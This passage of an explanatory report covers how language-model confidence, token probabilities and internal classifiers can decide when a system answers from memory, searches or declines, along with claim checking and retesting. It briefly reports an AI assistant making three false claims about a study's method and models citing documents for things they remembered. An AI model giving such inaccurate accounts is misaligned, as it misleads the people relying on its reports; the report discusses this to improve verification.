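Ding also compared agreement with stated confidence on 50 of the GPQA questions, and neither was clearly better. But agreement is more expensive to measure, because generating ten answers costs roughly ten times as much as generating one, which may be more than the cost of a search.

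### Signals inside the model

The probabilities of an answer's tokens can also indicate the model's confidence in it. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports that the average log-probability of an answer's tokens was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73% to 86% of the time. Computing this average requires only one answer, but many commercial providers don't let customers see the token probabilities.

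Models also seem to use internal confidence to decide whether to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions. Token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, but both helped predict when a model would abstain. Gemma 3 27B abstained less when the researchers strengthened a confidence signal inside it, and more when they weakened the signal.

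The models also changed how often they abstained when the prompt gave a different confidence threshold. Stating the threshold in the prompt is therefore worthwhile, although a model whose confidence is badly calibrated will still apply it badly. Training may also help. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train one model to follow different thresholds, whereas training with a fixed penalty teaches it only one.

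A different internal signal can help after a search, by showing whether the documents are good enough to answer from. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, tested this on 16 models with 90 million to 32 billion weights:

1. They took 2,391 questions and replaced names in the documents with invented ones, so that models could not answer from memory.
2. They made three sets of five documents for each question. One set contained the answer, one lacked it, and one contained two conflicting answers.
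3. They recorded the model's representation of the last token in the prompt, before it wrote anything.
4. They trained a simple statistical classifier to tell from that representation which kind of set the model had received.

The classifier was right 69% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 33% for guessing. It classed 6% to 14% of the insufficient or conflicting sets as safe to answer from. Prompting the models directly usually worked much worse, though with gpt-oss-20b the best prompt and the classifier both reached 82%.

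This classifier doesn't show whether a remembered answer is right, so it can't be used to decide when to skip a search. It can make searching safer by triggering another search, a report of a conflict or a refusal to answer. If it cut wrong answers in the 200-question example from 14% to 7%, but also blocked right answers to 5% of the questions, the look-up score with $k = 4$ would rise from 0.195 to 0.425, ignoring the small cost of running the classifier. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company could use it with an open model but not with a typical commercial service.

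None of these signals reduces errors by itself. A well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026).

### Whether models search when they should

Many products let the model decide whether to search. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, updated with tests from August 2026) measured how well this works for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. One set had 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' training, such as who currently runs a company. The models searched for 87.5% to 94% of them. They got every question wrong when they didn't search, and their overall accuracy was between 61% and 71%.

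Another set had 783 questions about older facts, which the models could in principle answer from memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the safest example because some of Kale's figures for the other models are inconsistent. It searched on 87% of these questions, almost as often as on the ones that needed a search (91%). Searching this often was reasonable, since it answered only 41% of the older questions correctly without search.

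Searching corrected 295 of Haiku's wrong answers and made 33 right ones wrong. On the questions where Haiku could have searched but didn't, it was right 79% of the time, just below the threshold for answering at all when $k$ is 4. Searching on some of those questions too would probably have improved its results.

Kale also concludes that models become overconfident when they can search, but the published numbers don't support this well. GPT-5 mini was right 84.6% of the time with search, so even if it had always stated 100% confidence, it would have overstated its accuracy by only about 15 points, which is less than the reported calibration error of 27 points.

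A model that decides to search can still answer wrongly. When asked who had run the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, one model searched for "OKF CEO" and named a later chief executive. Among the Haiku errors that Kale examined on questions about facts that had changed, 39% came from a poor search query, 48% from poor sources, and only 13% from misusing good evidence.

Software can take over from the model both the decision to search and the search itself. Kale tried this on the changed facts by running a Google search for every question and giving the model a summary of the top two results. Accuracy rose by 19 to 25 percentage points, to between 85% and 91%. The models had skipped the search for at most 12.5% of the questions, so much of the gain must have come from better search results.

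### The case for always looking up

The simpler policy of looking everything up is attractive because a company would not need to measure the model's confidence when it answers from memory or maintain a threshold. The usual objections are that lookups take time, cost money and can distract the model.

Kale's searches cost one cent each, not counting the extra text the model had to read. With $k = 4$, turning a wrong answer into a right one gains 5 points. If each search deducts 0.02 points, searching breaks even when it corrects one answer in 250, provided it doesn't spoil other answers. Delay matters more in a live conversation, but a mechanic about to tighten a bolt can usually wait a few seconds.

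The risk that search results will distract a model is harder to dismiss. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the rate at which models correctly declined to answer the others fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Search also doubled the computation used per correct response.

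Most of that fall in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell by only about 2.5 points. Telling six of the models that abstention was acceptable raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

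For exact technical facts, a good default is to look up every answer, as long as the system can still decline to answer after a search. Memory is more useful for general explanations, where a small error does little harm and torque tables would not help. A company should let a model answer other kinds of questions from memory only if its own tests show that memory scores better than lookup on them.

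### Questions that must go to the documents

Some questions should always trigger a search, however confident the model is:

- Exact values and identifiers, such as torque limits, doses, part numbers and web addresses
- Anything that depends on an edition, a date, a place or the company's own equipment
- Requests for a quotation or a source
- Anything where a wrong answer could injure someone or damage equipment

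Where possible, ordinary software should enforce the rule for when a model must search, because a model that fails to recognise a gap in its knowledge may also fail to search. For example, the software can trigger a search whenever a question contains a product number, a unit or a word such as "maximum" or "current". Some of these searches will be unnecessary, but they use few resources.

### Labelling and checking each claim

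If a reply draws on both memory and a document, the reader needs to know which claims came from each. A reply about a failed bolt might give the torque limit with a link to the manual, then explain metal fatigue under the label "General knowledge, not checked against the manual". The model shouldn't assign these labels alone, since Abbas and colleagues found that models often cite a document for something they remembered. It is safer for the software to treat every claim as unchecked until it finds support for that claim in the cited passage.

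A program can check quotations and numbers in four steps:

1. Open the cited page in the stored collection and confirm that it is from the current edition.
2. For a quotation, remove line breaks and extra spaces, then look for the exact words.
3. For a number, look for the value and its unit together, allowing approved conversions such as 80 newton-metres for 59 pound-feet.
4. For a value in a table, confirm that the row and column match the question.

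The third step would reject "53 pound-feet" but accept "53 newton-metres" as the limit for dry threads. Only the fourth step would show that this value is for lubricated threads.

Strict matching will reject some right answers. Sánchez found that a grader had failed answers such as "$8.4M" because it expected "$8.4 million". Accepting more formats changed 46 results from wrong to right, but each new format can also let wrong answers pass. People should check a sample of the results, as they should when a model does the grading.

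Checking the numbers also doesn't verify the explanation around them. When Sánchez used Claude Fable 5 to help prepare the paper, it gave accurate tables of results but made three false claims about how the study worked. This is a single case, but the same could easily happen in a maintenance report. An explanation that affects a decision needs its own source or a person to check it.

### What to log and when to test again

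Besides the searches and passages needed to diagnose errors, the log should record why the system chose to answer, search or decline. This includes the confidence figure, the threshold, the label on each claim and the result of each check. The log should also record the exact versions of the model, prompt and document collection. The course runs that Ding analysed had no record of the exact model versions, so Ding had to run a smaller test to see whether the main pattern held for a known version.

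Different changes call for different tests:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version | Memory and look-up in every confidence band |
| New prompt | Abstention, stated confidence and a sample of answers |
| New retriever, or more passages per question | Look-up in every band, and any classifier that judges the passages |
| New edition of a manual | Questions about the changed pages, and whether the old edition still appears in searches |
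| No known change | A small random sample each month |

A newer model can be riskier than an older one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the newest Google models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, but it had the worst Brier score of all 15 models. Classifiers that use a model's internal signals also need retesting when the model or prompt changes. Huq and colleagues found that theirs worked across several fine-tuned versions of a small model, but not between those versions and the original. It also did worse when the prompt put the question before the documents or included more documents than in training.

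A small test can catch a large drop in reliability. If a model used to be right 90% of the time in its top confidence band, the team could ask it 50 new questions from that band after an update. If its accuracy were unchanged, it would get ten or more wrong only about 2.5% of the time, so that result is a good reason to stop the model from answering from memory until the team has run a full test.
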